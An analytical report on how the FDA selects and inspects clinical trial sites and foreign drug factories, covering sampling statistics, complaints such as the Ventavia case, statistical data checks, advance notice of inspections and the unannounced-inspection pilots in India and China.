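In this example, a moderately good tool roughly triples the chance of a catch, which more than makes up for inspectors missing half the problems. But if the shortlist contains only one bad site, which is the average for a tool with no predictive power, the chance is 15% and the ranking has achieved almost nothing. A tool can also do harm, because if it tends to shortlist large hospitals and the bad sites are all small clinics, the shortlist may contain no bad sites.

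### Number of visits and coverage

In a large population of sites, the chance of finding a bad one through random inspections depends much more on the number of sites inspected than on the share. If 5% of sites are bad, inspecting 3 of 100 gives a 14% chance of reaching at least one, while inspecting 30 of 1,000 gives a 79% chance, although coverage is 3% in both cases. Inspecting 3 sites gives a chance of about 14% whether the trial has 100 sites or 10,000.

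The low coverage of American trial sites therefore matters less for some purposes than it seems to. If the 609 site inspections classified in fiscal 2024 had been a random sample, and inspectors had found every problem, the FDA could have measured a 2% rate of bad sites to within about one percentage point. The current approach can't produce this useful estimate, because the FDA picks sites for their importance and apparent risk.

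Coverage does matter when the aim is to find one particular bad site. The chance that a random sample includes it equals the share of sites inspected, which is 3% in the first example and 6% in the second. Coverage also largely determines the chance of finding a bad site when a trial has only two or three, whatever the trial's size. Adding honest sites to such a trial without adding inspections makes the bad ones harder to find.

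The FDA would have to inspect many more sites than it does for one application to be fairly sure of including a bad one. If 5 of 100 sites were bad, it would have to inspect 45 at random for a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If 5% of a very large number of sites were bad, it would have to inspect 59 for the same chance.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the FDA inspects 3 of 100 sites at random and finds nothing wrong. Even if inspectors never miss a problem, many of the sites could still be bad. If 62 were bad, the chance of picking three good ones would be just over 5%, so at the usual 95% confidence level the FDA could only rule out 63 or more bad sites. Clean inspections of 9 out of 153 sites would rule out 43 or more. Nobody thinks that a quarter of the sites in a major vaccine trial are fraudulent, but that confidence comes from other evidence, not from the nine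 inspections.

A clean result from a targeted sample is more reassuring if the tool works, because the FDA has checked the most suspicious sites and the others are probably better. How much better depends on the tool's accuracy, which is unknown. Applied Clinical Trials reported that, in the tool's early days, an FDA official told an industry meeting that the agency wanted to calculate how findings from a few sites might apply to a whole application.

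Small samples are much better at finding faults that affect a whole trial. If the sponsor's instructions were confusing or its software recorded doses wrongly, the problem should show up at almost any site. If each visit had a 50% chance of detecting it, three visits would find it 88% of the time. Inspectors can also visit the sponsor, and one reason to do so is what they find at trial sites. A clean inspection also gives the reviewer some evidence about that site's data, which can matter a lot if the site enrolled a large part of the trial.

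### Sampling within a site

An inspector takes a second sample after arriving, by choosing which participants' records to read. The number varies between visits because the centre can set a minimum in its assignment. In the five applications that Hein and colleagues studied, the median enrolment per site was 13. An inspector could probably read every participant's records at many sites, but has to choose at a site with hundreds of participants.

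The same formula applies to the records within a site. Suppose a site treated 200 people, staff falsified the records of 10, and the inspector reads 20 at random. The chance of opening at least one false record is 66%. If staff falsified only one record, the chance is 10%. An inspector may open a false record without recognising it, so these figures are upper limits on the detection rate for such a site. With a detection rate of 66%, the 14% in the first example falls to just under 10%.

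Inspectors can start with unusual records instead of choosing at random, because the sponsor's listings cover each participant's eligibility, treatment, adverse events, test results and outcomes. The FDA wants these listings to include the raw measurements as well as the final result. In a painkiller trial, for example, an inspector can compare the pain scores in the listing with the participant's diary instead of relying on an average that the sponsor calculated.

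Reading more records does not help inspectors detect entries that somebody invented in the chart itself, or side effects that a participant mentioned but the nurse never wrote down.

A sample also can't include anyone who is missing from the list, so the FDA asks for a listing of everyone who agreed to take part, including those who didn't qualify and why. An inspector who finds a signed consent form from somebody not on the list has good reason to ask questions. *Standardized Format for Electronic Submission of Marketing Application Content* (2024), the FDA notice that announced the final guidance, closed a similar gap in the list of sites by clarifying that sponsors must include sites that screened people but never enrolled anyone.

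### Complaints and the Ventavia case

A complaint from someone who works at a site can lead the FDA directly to the problem. Most of the 600 to 800 complaints and required reports that reach its drug centre each year are about clinical investigators. Staff assess whether each is credible and deserves an inspection, giving priority to possible data falsification, harm to participants and studies of vulnerable people. If they already plan to inspect the site for a marketing application, they may combine the two visits.

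Most reports do not lead to an inspection. GAO estimated that 13% of the 8,578 inspections of clinical research on drugs between fiscal 2012 and March 2023 were for cause. That is about 100 a year, or roughly one for every seven reports. Many of the reports may be minor, so this does not show that the FDA neglects serious ones.

The best-known recent complaint concerned Ventavia Research Group, which ran three of the sites in Pfizer's covid-19 vaccine trial. Brook Jackson, who had worked for Ventavia, complained to the FDA about how the company was running the trial there. By then, Ventavia had enrolled more than 1,000 of the trial's roughly 44,000 participants and was still recruiting, according to The BMJ's *Responses to BMJ investigation*. Jackson later gave the journal dozens of documents, photographs, recordings and emails. Some of the messages showed senior staff worrying that the FDA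 might turn up.

The FDA did not inspect any of the three sites after the complaint. When The BMJ asked why, a spokesperson declined to comment on an ongoing matter and said the agency had full confidence in the data behind the vaccine. Pfizer said it had received an anonymous complaint about Ventavia in September 2020, had corrected problems where necessary, and had found nothing that would invalidate the data. It did not tell the journal whether the trial's analyses included the data from these sites. Ventavia told other news organisations that Jackson had not worked on the trial. The BMJ says her documents disprove this.

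The allegations therefore have some support, but no FDA inspection established or refuted them. Pfizer's reply suggests that at least something needed correcting. That does not mean the vaccine's results were wrong. A thousand people are little more than 2% of the participants, and leaving them out would probably have changed the overall result very little, though another former employee told the journal that Ventavia eventually recruited many more. The possible risk to participants at those sites was still reason enough to investigate.

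The second worked example used three bad sites to match this case. Nine random visits would have had a 17% chance of including at least one Ventavia site, and the FDA would have had no indication from them of which of the 153 sites to worry about. The complaint named all three Ventavia sites, and visiting them would have added three inspections to the nine the FDA carried out.

### Statistical checks on submitted data

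Reviewers can also look for bad sites by analysing the trial data. The CluePoints software is based on the assumption that sites in the same trial should produce similar data, apart from chance and known differences such as the ethnic mix of the patients. It compares each site's data with data from all the other sites, one variable at a time. Each test gives a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if the site were no different from the rest. The software combines a site's p-values into a single figure, and Hein and colleagues flagged any site where this figure was below 0.05.

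The software's main advantage over inspection is that it can check every site, so the result doesn't depend on which sites are picked. It is good at finding sites with strangely uniform measurements or far fewer adverse events than elsewhere. But an unusual site may just have unusual patients, and somebody has to look at the original records to find out. The software is also less reliable for small sites, where a few participants can differ from the average by chance, and it can't find a fault that all the sites share. It may also miss invented numbers that are kept close to the trial's average.

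The results also depend on how detailed the data are. Hein and colleagues ran the software on the full participant data and again on the site summaries that the FDA's tool uses. The two sets of results had an average correlation of only 0.29. The summaries are quick to process, but they probably omit much of the information needed to identify a bad site.

### Bioequivalence laboratories

Statistical checks have proved especially useful for bioequivalence studies. These test whether a generic drug enters the bloodstream at the same rate and to the same extent as the original, usually by measuring blood concentrations in a small number of volunteers. Concentrations rise and fall differently in each person, so nearly identical curves from two volunteers are suspicious.

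Two well-known cases involved contract research companies in India. In 2015 FDA inspectors visited Semler Research in Bangalore, and the agency concluded that the company had substituted and manipulated volunteers' samples. The following year, it told drug companies to repeat their Semler studies elsewhere. In 2021 it rejected studies by two other companies, Synchron and Panexcell, after inspections and an analysis of their data led it to conclude that both had created false data. A regulator made these findings, not a court, but they are much stronger than an unproven complaint.

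Such laboratories are easier to oversee than trial sites. They work for many drug companies, so analysts can compare results from different applications, and a problem found at one laboratory can cast doubt on dozens of studies. There are also far fewer of them. *CREST Site Selection Model Overview* (Davila, 2024) describes an FDA team that keeps an inventory of just over 1,000 clinical and laboratory sites worldwide. The team assesses the sites in every application that contains such studies, and completed more than 2,300 assessments in 2023.

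The team considers over 30 factors, including previous inspections, complaints and information from other regulators. It also looks for signs such as a large number of repeated laboratory analyses or an address that doesn't match the company's website. The scoring tool for ordinary trial sites doesn't seem to use these signs. The team relies mainly on judgement, although it is adding quantitative tools. With 137 inspections classified in fiscal 2024, the FDA could have reached up to 14% of the sites in the inventory in a year, compared with about 1% of ordinary trial sites.

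### Remote assessments

The FDA can also examine a site remotely, by requesting documents, holding a video meeting or taking a live video tour. This is called a remote regulatory assessment, and it is not legally an inspection. Sites could refuse to take part until Congress let the agency demand records before or instead of an inspection, in the same 2022 law that clarified its inspection authority. Video remains voluntary, according to GAO.

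The FDA has used remote assessments mostly for bioequivalence studies, which accounted for 262 of the 321 remote assessments of clinical research on drugs that GAO counted from fiscal 2020 to March 2023. The agency approved four brand-name drug applications with the help of remote assessments and other alternatives to inspection, and used the same methods to evaluate studies for another 285 drugs. The FDA reports that it completed 48 remote assessments of bioequivalence studies in fiscal 2024.

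This focus makes sense because much of a laboratory's evidence is electronic files from its instruments, which an analyst can study from anywhere. At a trial site, the inspector may need to search paper charts, question the nurse who filled them in, and ask for another record straight away when something looks wrong. A remote assessment can still help the FDA decide whether to visit, or follow up a specific complaint when travel is impossible.

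## How much warning do inspected sites get, and why?

The FDA usually phones a trial site in the United States before inspecting it, and gives sites abroad more notice. It usually inspects American drug factories without warning, but has typically given foreign ones about three months' notice.

| | In the United States | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Trial sites | Usually announced, often less than two weeks ahead | Usually announced, further ahead than in the United States |
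| Drug factories | Usually unannounced, unless the FDA is reviewing a new product | Usually announced, about 12 weeks ahead if the inspectors come from the United States |

The FDA's December 2025 guidance on bioresearch monitoring describes the agency's practice for trial sites and sets no minimum notice beyond a "reasonable time". Sites abroad get earlier notice because FDA staff need official clearance to travel to the country. The two weeks in the table come from *FDA Inspections*, a page of advice from the University of California, San Francisco, to its own researchers, so other sites may get a different amount of notice.

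The agency can also arrive at a trial site without warning, in any country, if notice might affect the inspection. A report that a doctor has invented patients would be an obvious reason. The guidance has no figures on how often the agency inspects sites unannounced.

Denigan-Macauley (2019), GAO's director of health care, told Congress in *Drug Safety* that the FDA almost always inspected American factories without warning but gave foreign ones up to 12 weeks' notice. However, when an inspection supports the review of a new product, the agency generally contacts the factory first, even in the United States, according to the FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device Inspection* (2024).

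Most trial-site inspections also support the review of a product, which seems to be part of the reason trial sites get more warning than American factories. The FDA tends to give notice when checking an application, and to arrive unannounced when it wants to see how a factory runs from day to day.

"Unannounced" has more than one meaning in these sources. In the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Food and Drug Administration's Foreign For-Cause Drug Inspection Program* (2022), it means that the inspector arrives with no notice. The FDA's current pilot in India and China also counts visits with up to 72 hours' notice as unannounced.

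### Where the inspector lives

The FDA has offices in China and India with their own drug inspectors, who give much less notice than inspectors travelling from the United States. According to Denigan-Macauley, the China office gave factories five business days' notice of routine inspections and no notice of for-cause inspections. The India office gave three to five days' notice, and could cut this to 30 minutes.

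But these inspectors took part in only 27% of the inspections in China and 10% of those in India in fiscal 2018. Staff from the United States did most of the rest, and all of the inspections in other foreign countries. So the amount of warning a foreign factory got depended largely on where its inspector lived, and much less on how risky the factory looked.

The FDA could shorten notice by expanding its local offices, but it has struggled even to fill the existing jobs. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) reports that four of the seven inspector positions in India and seven of the nine in China were vacant in June 2024. Staff worried about future lockdowns in China and how its authorities enforce national security laws.

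GAO's work on factories did not cover trial sites, so the 12-week figure should not be applied to them, although inspectors going to a foreign hospital face many of the same travel problems. The FDA's guidance does not specify how much notice to give before foreign trial inspections.

### Why the FDA gives notice

The FDA gives notice of trial inspections mainly to confirm the address and make sure the right records and people will be there. Once a trial has ended, the charts may be in storage and the nurse who filled them in may have moved to another job. The clinical investigator is usually a practising doctor and may be in the operating theatre when the inspector arrives.

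Avoiding disruption to patients seems a good reason to give a working hospital notice, though the guidance does not mention it. A surprise visit could take staff away from people who need treatment, most of whom are not in the trial.

The FDA has given a longer list of reasons for announcing foreign factory inspections. The HHS Office of Inspector General cites a 2002 FDA travel guide, which lists the risk that the factory may be idle or not making the relevant product. The guide also includes political sensitivities, local holidays and the need for English-speaking staff. FDA officials told GAO that the agency wanted the factory's help with travel arrangements and needed to keep its inspectors safe.

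A wasted visit is expensive. Inspectors from the United States usually travel for three weeks at a time and do two or three inspections back to back, sometimes in different countries. If a factory is closed when they arrive, they can't easily come back the following week.

GAO's *Drug Safety* (2022) notes that US-based inspectors may need several months to get visas and make travel arrangements. That explains why the FDA has to plan early, but not why it has to tell the factory early. It would have to do so only if the inspector needed the factory's help, for example with an invitation letter for the visa. When the FDA tried shorter notice in India in 2014 and 2015, its own staff and the State Department handled invitation letters and hotel bookings. The agency then stopped involving factories in its travel arrangements.

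Unannounced inspections are harder to carry out in China. FDA officials told GAO that a new visa process and new laws on espionage and national security had slowed the pilot there. For safety, the agency also decided to send two inspectors on each unannounced visit in the pilot, although most inspectors had previously gone alone.

The travel reasons apply to trials too, since an inspector of a foreign hospital needs a visa and a safe way to get there. But the worry about an idle production line has no real equivalent once a trial is over, because the inspector is there to read records.

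### Delays, refusals and authority abroad

The law doesn't require the FDA to announce inspections of drug factories, and an American factory can't turn inspectors away for arriving unannounced. Refusing entry, or refusing to let the FDA see or copy certain records, is prohibited and carries penalties.

Congress added a stronger sanction for drug makers in 2012 and extended it to device makers in 2017. If a factory delays, denies, limits or refuses an inspection, the law treats the products made there as adulterated, even if nobody has found anything wrong with them. The FDA's examples of delay include a factory that:

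- won't agree to a start date, or asks to postpone without a reasonable explanation
- doesn't answer when the agency tries to contact it
- leaves the inspector in a conference room without the necessary documents or people
- agrees to a date and then has no relevant staff on site, or has shut down production, when the inspector arrives

The agency does accept reasonable explanations. A factory that runs its production line once a month may ask for a date when the line will be working. It may also need extra time if the inspector wants English translations that are not readily available, or a very large number of records.

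Giving notice helps the FDA here by removing some excuses. A factory that agreed to a date weeks ago can't easily explain why its head of quality control is away. During a surprise inspection, the absence may be innocent, and the FDA says minor delays are generally reasonable if the factory is trying in good faith to cooperate.

The FDA needs the foreign government's permission and the company's cooperation to inspect a factory in another country. Its power over foreign factories comes mainly from its control of the American market. It can issue an import alert to notify its staff that they may detain a factory's products at the border. A company that depends on American sales therefore has a strong reason to let inspectors in.

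This sanction is a poor fit for trial sites. It applies to places that make, process, pack or hold drugs or devices. A hospital stores the experimental drug during a trial, so the wording may cover it, but the hospital has no exports for the FDA to detain. An American site that refused an inspection would probably be committing a prohibited act, since the 2022 paragraph on research is in the same section of the law as the rules for factories. A site also could not avoid an inspection by ignoring the FDA's calls, because under the guidance on trial inspections, a failure to acknowledge the notice should not delay the start.

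The agency's best leverage over a foreign trial site is probably its ability to decline to rely on the site's results if it can't check the records. Doing so hurts the sponsor much more than the hospital, so the sponsor has a good reason to choose sites that will cooperate and to press them if they hesitate.

### What a warning allows

An inspected party can use the time before an announced visit to correct real faults, tidy or complete its records, and decide who will meet the inspector. The FDA gives notice partly to encourage this preparation, because it wants the records to be in order and the right people to be present. But the inspector may then see conditions that are better than usual, or records that somebody has altered.

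The best evidence on this is GAO's interviews with 18 FDA drug inspectors for the 2019 testimony. They included all 12 members of a US-based team that inspects only foreign factories, and six inspectors from the China and India offices. Fourteen of the 18 saw downsides to announcing foreign inspections, mainly that factories could fix problems before the inspector arrived, for example by cleaning up the plant or by updating written procedures and creating new ones. Twelve inspectors generally preferred unannounced visits.

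These inspectors had inspected many foreign factories, and their views deserve some weight. GAO documented those views and how much notice the FDA gave, but it only inferred that factories had used the time to their advantage, saying that notice "may" have given them the opportunity. The HHS Office of Inspector General went further and warned that a factory could conceal faults or destroy records, but this was also only a possibility. Senator Chuck Grassley appealed to common sense when he told a 2020 hearing that 12 weeks was "plenty of time to doctor up a facility".

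The FDA couldn't have settled the question with its own data at the time, because until June 2020 its database had no field for whether an inspection was announced. One inspector told GAO that no data showed whether unannounced inspections worked better.

Some inspectors also said they could still find serious problems on announced visits, for example from the time stamps in electronic records, which a factory can't easily alter. Three inspectors saw benefits in giving notice, such as allowing a factory seeking approval for a new product time to gather its documents and staff.

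Notice probably has a different effect at a trial site than at a factory. When a factory repairs a leaking pipe because an inspector is coming, its products become safer, at least for a while. A clinic can't go back and perform a blood test that it missed a year ago. Its staff can find a mislaid laboratory report and file it correctly, which is helpful, or they can fill in a blank form and backdate it. In an electronic system, an audit trail may expose the backdating, but on paper the two can be hard to tell apart. Two weeks is enough time to fill in a few forms, but not to rewrite the records of hundreds of participants convincingly.

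Complete surprise may be impossible anyway. An investigator who enrolled many participants in an important trial can guess that an inspection is likely once the sponsor has applied to market the drug.

### What the FDA reveals in advance

How much the FDA tells a site may matter as much as how early it calls. UCSF advises its investigators to ask whether the inspection is routine or for cause, whether it covers one protocol or all their studies, how long it will last and what the daily schedule will be. UCSF also gives them a form to record the answers.

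FDA inspectors may answer some of these questions and give a general idea of the records they will want, but they can withhold the specific reason for the inspection until the opening meeting. They can also announce the date of a visit but wait until that day to choose which participants' charts to read. A site that had falsified a few charts would then have to prepare all of them or hope that the inspector picked others.

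Inspectors can do something similar in factories. If someone has complained that workers are not recording production data as they work, the FDA's investigations manual suggests that the inspector may want to watch production immediately after showing credentials, before the introductory meeting or a tour of the plant. Even on an announced visit, this would give the workers in that area less time to prepare.

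### Announced visits to suspect factories

The FDA announced most of the foreign for-cause inspections that the HHS Office of Inspector General examined in its 2022 audit, even though the case for surprise seems strongest when the agency already suspects a problem. The audit covered all 68 such inspections of drug factories from January 2018 to March 2019. The FDA had announced 54 of them and had no record of whether it had announced another eight, so only six were clearly unannounced.

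Of the 54 announced inspections, 32 (59%) were at factories whose previous inspection had ended with an official action verdict. In one case, the FDA wrote to a factory in November 2017 about a visit planned for February 2018, although the previous inspection had led to a warning letter.

This may be less bad than it looks. For-cause inspections include visits to check whether a factory has corrected earlier violations, so we should expect many of these factories to have a bad record. A deadline three months away may even help if the purpose is to get a fault repaired. But an announced visit is a poor way to find out whether the repair will last, and it makes little sense when the FDA is following up a tip about concealment.

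The auditors were also concerned that the FDA had removed a requirement from its investigations manual. Under the 2018 version, staff deciding whether to announce a visit had to consider the factory's inspection history, including any official action verdict and whether the factory had made people and documents available in the past.

In 2017 Congress required the FDA to announce all inspections of medical device factories except for-cause ones. When the agency revised its procedures to comply, it dropped the test of inspection history for every type of facility, including drug factories, which the new law did not cover. The HHS Office of Inspector General warned that this could lead to fewer unannounced inspections of foreign drug factories. The office did not measure whether that happened, and the pandemic would make any comparison with the following years difficult, because the FDA paused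 most inspections in March 2020 and announced all of them, at home and abroad, from July 2020.

### Interpreters supplied by the inspected firm

Notice also gives a foreign factory time to find an interpreter, and the FDA generally relies on the factory to provide one. The interpreter may be a factory employee, an outside professional the factory has hired, or a consultant. Fourteen of the 18 inspectors GAO interviewed said this arrangement could cause concern, and 11 mentioned doubts about the translation's accuracy.

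An employee who interprets for the inspector has a conflict of interest and may lack the technical vocabulary. One inspector said that consultants who interpreted sometimes seemed to be coaching the factory's staff. Another had to conduct interviews with a translation app on a phone at a Chinese factory that had promised English-speaking employees but had none. Inspectors found language a bigger problem in China and Japan than in India and Europe.

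The FDA had similar worries. According to internal documents that GAO reviewed for its 2022 report, the agency could not judge the competence of a factory's interpreter or independently verify that the translation was complete. Nobody seems to have measured how often interpreters mislead inspectors, whether deliberately or by mistake.

GAO's evidence again concerns factories, but the language problem could be at least as serious at a foreign trial site. An inspector can read a blood pressure value in almost any language, but may need a translator to understand a doctor's handwritten note about a possible side effect.

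Unannounced visits increase the need for independent interpreters, because an inspector who arrives by surprise can't count on the factory to have an interpreter ready. The FDA has brought local employees from its own office to interpret during unannounced for-cause inspections in China. Inspectors valued knowing that the translation was accurate, but an official said the agency lacked the resources to bring these employees on every inspection.

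The FDA has designed a pilot that would use State Department interpreters for some inspections in mainland China and compare them with inspections that rely on the factory's interpreter. The agency wants to know whether the choice of interpreter affects how thorough and timely an inspection is, and what each option costs. It plans between 34 and 119 inspections, depending on how precise the results need to be.

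The FDA first planned to start the interpreter pilot in May 2020, but withdrew its staff from China that February because of covid-19. It later gave priority to the pilot of unannounced inspections. In July 2025 it told GAO that it could not begin the interpreter pilot until it received the necessary resources.

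## What have the unannounced inspection pilots in India and China shown?

The FDA has run two pilots of unannounced inspections abroad, both at drug factories rather than trial sites. In the first, in India from 2014 to 2015, inspectors reportedly caught workers forging records. The second began in 2022 and was meant to compare unannounced with preannounced visits, but the FDA does not appear to have published the results. We therefore have fairly good evidence that some factories used advance notice to deceive inspectors, but no reliable estimate of how much more inspectors find when they arrive unannounced.

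### India, 2014 to 2015

Most of what is publicly known about the 2014 pilot's findings comes from one journalist, Katherine Eban, whose book *Bottle of Lies* appeared in 2019. Eban says she worked from about 20,000 internal FDA documents, as well as company records and confidential sources, but outsiders can't check her account against the pilot's data.

Altaf Lal, who became head of the FDA's India office in June 2013, proposed the pilot. In May 2013 Ranbaxy, then India's largest drug company, had pleaded guilty to seven felonies related to falsified quality data. Lal told headquarters that some factories had written instructions for employees to create false records before FDA inspections. He wanted the FDA to give little or no notice of any inspection in India, and to stop companies from arranging the inspectors' travel. The FDA agreed in December 2013.

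Inspectors' travel arrangements had alerted companies to their visits. According to Eban, hotel staff passed on inspectors' itineraries, and executives from different companies shared the news in a WhatsApp group. Companies also took inspectors shopping, golfing and to the Taj Mahal. Atul Agrawal, the FDA officer whom Lal put in charge of communications with the inspectors, booked their travel through the US embassy because people in the FDA's India office had been leaking plans to the industry.

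The first visit was due on a Monday in early January 2014, at a Ranbaxy factory in northern India. Agrawal feared that the date had leaked, so he booked flights outside the FDA's travel system and sent the two inspectors on Sunday morning instead. In the quality control laboratory they found dozens of workers preparing for the inspection. Some workers were backdating forms for training, cleaning and laboratory tests, and a notebook listed the documents they still had to forge. The FDA sent a warning letter and blocked the factory's drugs from the American market. This was probably the factory in Toansa, Punjab, where a 2014 FDA inspection found drug-testing violations and led to a similar ban, according to MPR News' *'Bottle of Lies' exposes the dark side of the generic-drug boom* (2019).

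If Eban's account is right, this visit is the best evidence from either pilot that notice helps a factory cheat, because the inspectors saw the cheating under way. It also suggests that a factory doesn't need three months' notice to cheat. The visit was supposed to be a surprise, but the workers expected the inspectors the next day and were still forging records.

On later visits, inspectors found birds inside a factory that made sterile products. At another, the sterility test records were in perfect order, but the samples did not exist. Surprise probably mattered more for finding the birds, which the factory could have removed before an announced visit. Inspectors who gave notice might still have exposed the invented tests by asking to see the samples.

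The only published number for the pilot's effect also comes from Eban, who writes that the rate of official action verdicts rose by almost 60%. Her Newsweek excerpt doesn't give a source for the figure, the starting rate, the number of inspections or the comparison period. The rise could have been from 10% to 16%, for example, or from 30% to 48%.

Congressional Republicans have also called the pilot a success. *E&C Republicans Press FDA Over Inadequate Inspection of Drug Manufacturing*, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's summary of a July 2023 letter, credits the pilot with exposing widespread misconduct, including falsified quality records, but gives no figures of its own. It also says the FDA had picked factories that it already believed had significant problems. That is hard to reconcile with Eban's description of a policy for all inspections in India, and it makes the 60% figure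 much harder to interpret.

### Why the FDA ended it

There are three explanations for the end of the 2014 pilot. The official one is in Denigan-Macauley's 2022 report for GAO, according to which the pilot ran from January 2014 to August 2015 and aimed to cut notice to one business day or less. FDA officials said that the pilot lacked a sufficient protocol and evaluation criteria, and covered only one country. They also wanted to analyse the data already collected and consider the effects on the FDA's resources and on companies in India.

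Eban writes that the FDA abruptly stopped the pilot in July 2015 and announced 14 months later, at a meeting in New Delhi, that it would return to giving advance notice of routine inspections. When a journalist later asked why, a spokesperson said only that the decision had followed an evaluation. Eban suggests that the motive was political. High brand-name drug prices had angered the public, and the FDA was under pressure to approve more cheap generics, many of which came from the factories it was penalising.

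The third explanation is that the FDA saw unannounced inspections as an obstacle to closer collaboration with India, according to press reports repeated in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Republicans Send Follow Up Letter to FDA*. The committee had asked the FDA for its reasons in July 2023 and had received no response when it sent the follow-up letter. In June 2024, it again listed the question as unanswered.

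The official reasons are plausible, because a scheme without a protocol or a comparison group could not have shown whether unannounced inspections worked. That was a reason to write a protocol, but it doesn't explain why the FDA went back to giving long notice in the meantime. The political and diplomatic motives may well have played a part, though there is little public evidence for them.

### The design of the current pilot

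Congress set aside $3.5 million of the FDA's fiscal 2021 budget for pilots in India and China, and told the agency to build on the earlier work. Inspections began in India in March 2022. Covid-19 restrictions were still preventing them in China that April, according to *Unannounced FDA inspections have started in India, not China*, from RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. In February 2024, RAPS reported testimony that the FDA was beginning the first phase in China, so the Chinese part probably started in late 2023 or soon afterwards.

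The FDA compares two groups of routine inspections, and plans about 250 in each across the two countries:

- *Unannounced*: the factory gets 72 hours' notice or less, and sometimes less than an hour.
- *Preannounced*: the factory gets at least eight weeks' notice.

A visit with two weeks' notice belongs to neither group. Leaving out such visits makes sense, because any effect should be easier to see when the two groups get very different amounts of warning.

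However, the definition of "unannounced" is loose. A visit on Monday morning still counts as unannounced if the factory learns of it on Friday morning, and the Ranbaxy case suggests how much work a laboratory can do in a weekend. If many visits in the unannounced group come with two or three days' warning, the pilot will probably understate the effect of giving no notice. Counting the visits made with no notice separately would reduce this problem.

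*The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates* (Sweeney, 2025), a talk by a deputy director of the FDA's drug inspectorate, lists what the agency has to evaluate. The main outcome is the number and type of violations in each group. The FDA is also supposed to weigh costs against benefits, identify barriers to unannounced visits, and suggest ways to treat foreign and American factories more equally. Its data come from its own records of time and money spent, surveys of the inspectors, and their written observations.

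The agency originally hoped to measure the effect on public health as well. That will be difficult with 500 inspections, because few are likely to prevent an injury that anybody can trace to a particular factory.

GAO recommended that the FDA apply five practices for designing a pilot:

- set clear and measurable objectives
- decide what information the evaluation needs and how to collect it
- plan how to analyse that information
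- assess whether the approach would work on a larger scale
- keep the people affected informed throughout

The FDA's evaluation plan followed all five practices, according to Denigan-Macauley, and GAO closed the recommendation. This is an improvement on 2014, when, by the FDA's own account, the first three were at least partly missing. But GAO judged the plan, not the results. None of the practices requires the FDA to assign factories to the two groups at random, and it isn't clear from GAO's reports whether it does. Without random assignment, a difference between the groups may have nothing to do with notice.

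The FDA divided the work in each country into three phases, with an evaluation after each. Officials told GAO that the final evaluation was several years away.

### Progress and obstacles

By May 2024, the FDA had started 142 of the roughly 500 inspections, as Denigan-Macauley's 2024 report shows:

| | India | China | Total | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced | 94 | 16 | 110 | about 250 |
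| Preannounced | 20 | 12 | 32 | about 250 |
| Total | 114 | 28 | 142 | about 500 |

The preannounced group had reached only 13% of its target, against 44% for the unannounced group. This is a problem because the precision of the comparison depends mostly on the smaller group.

Sweeney put the pilot at about 61% complete in October 2025, with the evaluation still in progress. *FDA official* (Eglovitch, 2026) put it at about 62% in early March 2026. If the target is still 500, the FDA added around 160 inspections in the 17 months to October 2025 and only about five in the next four months, though the second number is very uncertain because of rounding. Even at the earlier pace, the FDA would not finish the inspections until late 2027.

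In fiscal 2023, the FDA carried out 302 drug inspections of all types in India and China combined. At that rate, the target of 500 pilot inspections equals more than a year and a half of inspections there.

Some of the practical problems were small. In April 2023, the FDA finished an internal evaluation of the pilot's first phase in India. On two unannounced visits, inspectors found another country's regulator already at the factory, which caused no difficulty. Two other inspections could not go ahead as planned because one factory had gone out of business and staff at the other, whose products were already under an import alert, said it wasn't ready. In both cases the inspectors went to a different factory the next day. The FDA concluded that it did not need to redesign the pilot.

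This finding bears on one of the FDA's traditional reasons for announcing foreign inspections, which was to avoid wasted journeys. It may not hold in countries with fewer factories. India has almost 600 that make drugs for the American market, but in a country with five, an inspector who finds one closed may have no other to visit.

Inspections have been harder in China, where the FDA has had to deal with a wider national security law as well as the new visa process. The House committee's July 2023 summary says the law covers data and materials related to "national interests", and warns that Chinese officials could use it to arrest inspectors or withhold a factory's records. This is the committee's reading of the law, and it cited no case of either happening to an FDA inspector. A year later, it was still asking the agency whether either had happened.

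Staff shortages have affected the pilot in both countries. Each unannounced visit requires two inspectors, which quickly ties up the available staff. The number of vacant posts for drug inspectors rose from 25 in November 2021 to 51 in June 2024. In the main pool of about 230 posts, the FDA hired 105 people between October 2021 and June 2024 and lost the same number. Most posts in its India and China offices were vacant.

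The exception was the team of US-based inspectors who work only abroad. It had filled 18 of its 21 posts by June 2024, up from 10 of 20 in late 2021, partly because the pilot's funding paid for more positions. The FDA had originally planned to rely on staff in its local offices for the pilot inspections, but later expected this team to carry out most of them.

In the mass layoffs of April 2025, the agency then lost many of the staff who arranged inspectors' travel. According to *FDA to expand unannounced foreign inspections after Trump executive order* (Eglovitch and Mezher, 2025), the agency reportedly paused the pilot as a result, and it was trying to rehire some of the travel staff within weeks. By March 2026, the drug inspectorate had just over 200 inspectors and planned to hire about 45 more.

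### The expansion since May 2025

On 6 May 2025, the FDA announced that it would use unannounced inspections more widely at foreign factories that make food, essential medicines and other medical products for Americans. President Trump had signed an executive order the day before to promote drug manufacturing in the United States. The FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, said that foreign companies had enjoyed a "double standard". The agency also promised clearer rules for inspectors on refusing hotels and transport from the companies they inspect, a problem Lal had raised more than eleven years earlier. It did not say how many unannounced inspections it planned or whether they would extend beyond India and China.

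According to the announcement, the FDA found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even though foreign factories had advance warning. This is little evidence about whether surprise helps inspectors find problems, because foreign factories may be worse on average, or the FDA may choose riskier ones to visit. If anything, the statistic shows that inspectors can find many serious problems on announced visits.

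Unannounced inspections have since become the norm for the FDA's local offices. Miller and Zeta give the totals and percentages for fiscal 2025 and for fiscal 2026 up to about August, from which one can work out the approximate numbers:

| Office and fiscal year | All inspections | Share unannounced | Unannounced | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2025 | 139 | 47% | about 65 | about 74 |
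| India, 2026 to date | 76 | 87% | about 66 | about 10 |
| China, 2025 | 192 | 19% | about 36 | about 156 |
| China, 2026 to date | 114 | 61% | about 70 | about 44 |

The rise in the unannounced share of inspections in India overstates the change. The India office had made about as many unannounced inspections by August as in the whole previous year, and the share rose mainly because the office made far fewer announced ones. In China, the number of unannounced inspections roughly doubled. With a month or two of the year left, total inspections in both countries were well below the previous year's, possibly because unannounced inspections take more staff or because the offices were short of inspectors for other reasons. The totals may include inspections of factories that make products other than drugs.

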